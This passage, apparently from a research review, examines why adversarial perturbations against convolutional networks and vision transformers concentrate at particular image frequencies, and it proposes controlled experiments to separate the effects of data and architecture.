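| Narrow filters, different at each position | 100% | 47.36% | 54.73% |
| Full-width filters | 100% | 39.80% | 40.97% |
| Fully connected | 100% | 46.37% | 41.21% |

Only the network with narrow filters shared across positions fully used the faint signals. The network whose narrow filters differed by position did much worse, so the bias depends on both narrow filters and sharing.

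This is good evidence that architecture affects which frequencies a network can learn from, but the effect also depends on the data. Ortega Caro and colleagues found the same differences between architectures on CIFAR-100 but none on MNIST, where they argue the high frequencies contain nothing useful. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed that high-pass filtered MNIST images are still easy to classify, so the faintness of the high frequencies may be a better explanation than a lack of information.

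On ImageNet, convolutional networks with narrow filters have their shortest margins at low frequencies, although the filters alone would make margins shortest at high frequencies. The low-frequency content of large photographs seems to outweigh the effect of the filters. On CIFAR-10, where the images are small and high frequencies are useful, the data and the architecture both shorten margins at high frequencies, so their effects are hard to separate.

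### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and combines information across the vectors through a mechanism called attention. It has almost no convolutions, so if narrow shared filters cause the high-frequency bias, transformers should show less of it.

Ortega Caro and colleagues trained transformers with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels on CIFAR-10, to accuracies of 78 to 80 per cent, and compared them with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at about the same accuracy. Under the same ℓ∞ attack, the perturbations against all three transformers had more energy at low frequencies than those against the ResNet. Smaller patches led to higher-frequency perturbations, as smaller filters had. The step that turns patches into vectors uses the same weights for every patch, so it is a convolution. When the researchers gave each patch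 its own weights, the perturbations moved to still lower frequencies.

The attack fooled every one of these networks on at least 99.7 per cent of images, so the transformers were no more robust at that attack size, even though avoiding convolution changed the frequencies of the perturbations. The experiment measured the spectrum of unrestricted perturbations, not the margin in each band, so it doesn't show how much larger a low-frequency attacker's perturbations would have to be.

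On ImageNet, the evidence is indirect. Amerehi and Healy fooled transformers with lower-frequency changes. This result and the noise measurements behind DPAttack suggest that low-frequency attacks should work at least as well against transformers as against convolutional networks. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the margin in each frequency band only for convolutional networks, so that prediction still needs a direct test at ImageNet scale.

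### What a decisive test would vary

Existing comparisons change several things at once. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in image size, number of classes and subject matter, and transformers are usually trained differently from convolutional networks. A decisive test would train a convolutional network, the same network with separate weights at each position, and a transformer on the same full-size photographs, with the same augmentation and to similar accuracy. It would repeat the training on frequency-reversed versions of the photographs. It would then use one white-box attack to measure margins in equal-sized orthogonal bands covering the whole spectrum, and divide each margin by the one expected in a random subspace.

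If the data alone set the margins, all architectures would have the same profile on the original photographs, and each profile would reverse exactly on the reversed photographs. Any departure from this pattern would measure the architecture's influence. Comparing the sum of the 1/D_j² with 1/D² would show whether the margins can be read as a spectrum of the normal to the decision boundary.

Another version of the dataset could separate the effect of amplitude from that of information. Multiplying each frequency band by its own constant, so that all bands vary equally, loses no information, because division restores the original images. If a network kept using the same features, its margin in each band would be multiplied by that band's constant. If the high-frequency margins were smaller than this, the network would have started using features it had not used before because they were faint.

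Running black-box attacks on the same networks would test whether needing fewer queries implies smaller margins. Against a network trained on reversed photographs, an attacker who samples noise from the highest DCT frequencies should save about as many queries as a low-frequency attacker saves against an ordinary network. The low-frequency attacker should do worse than one who searches the full space. If the low-frequency attacker still saved queries there, the savings would have to come from something other than the boundary's location, such as how smooth noise passes through the network's early layers.
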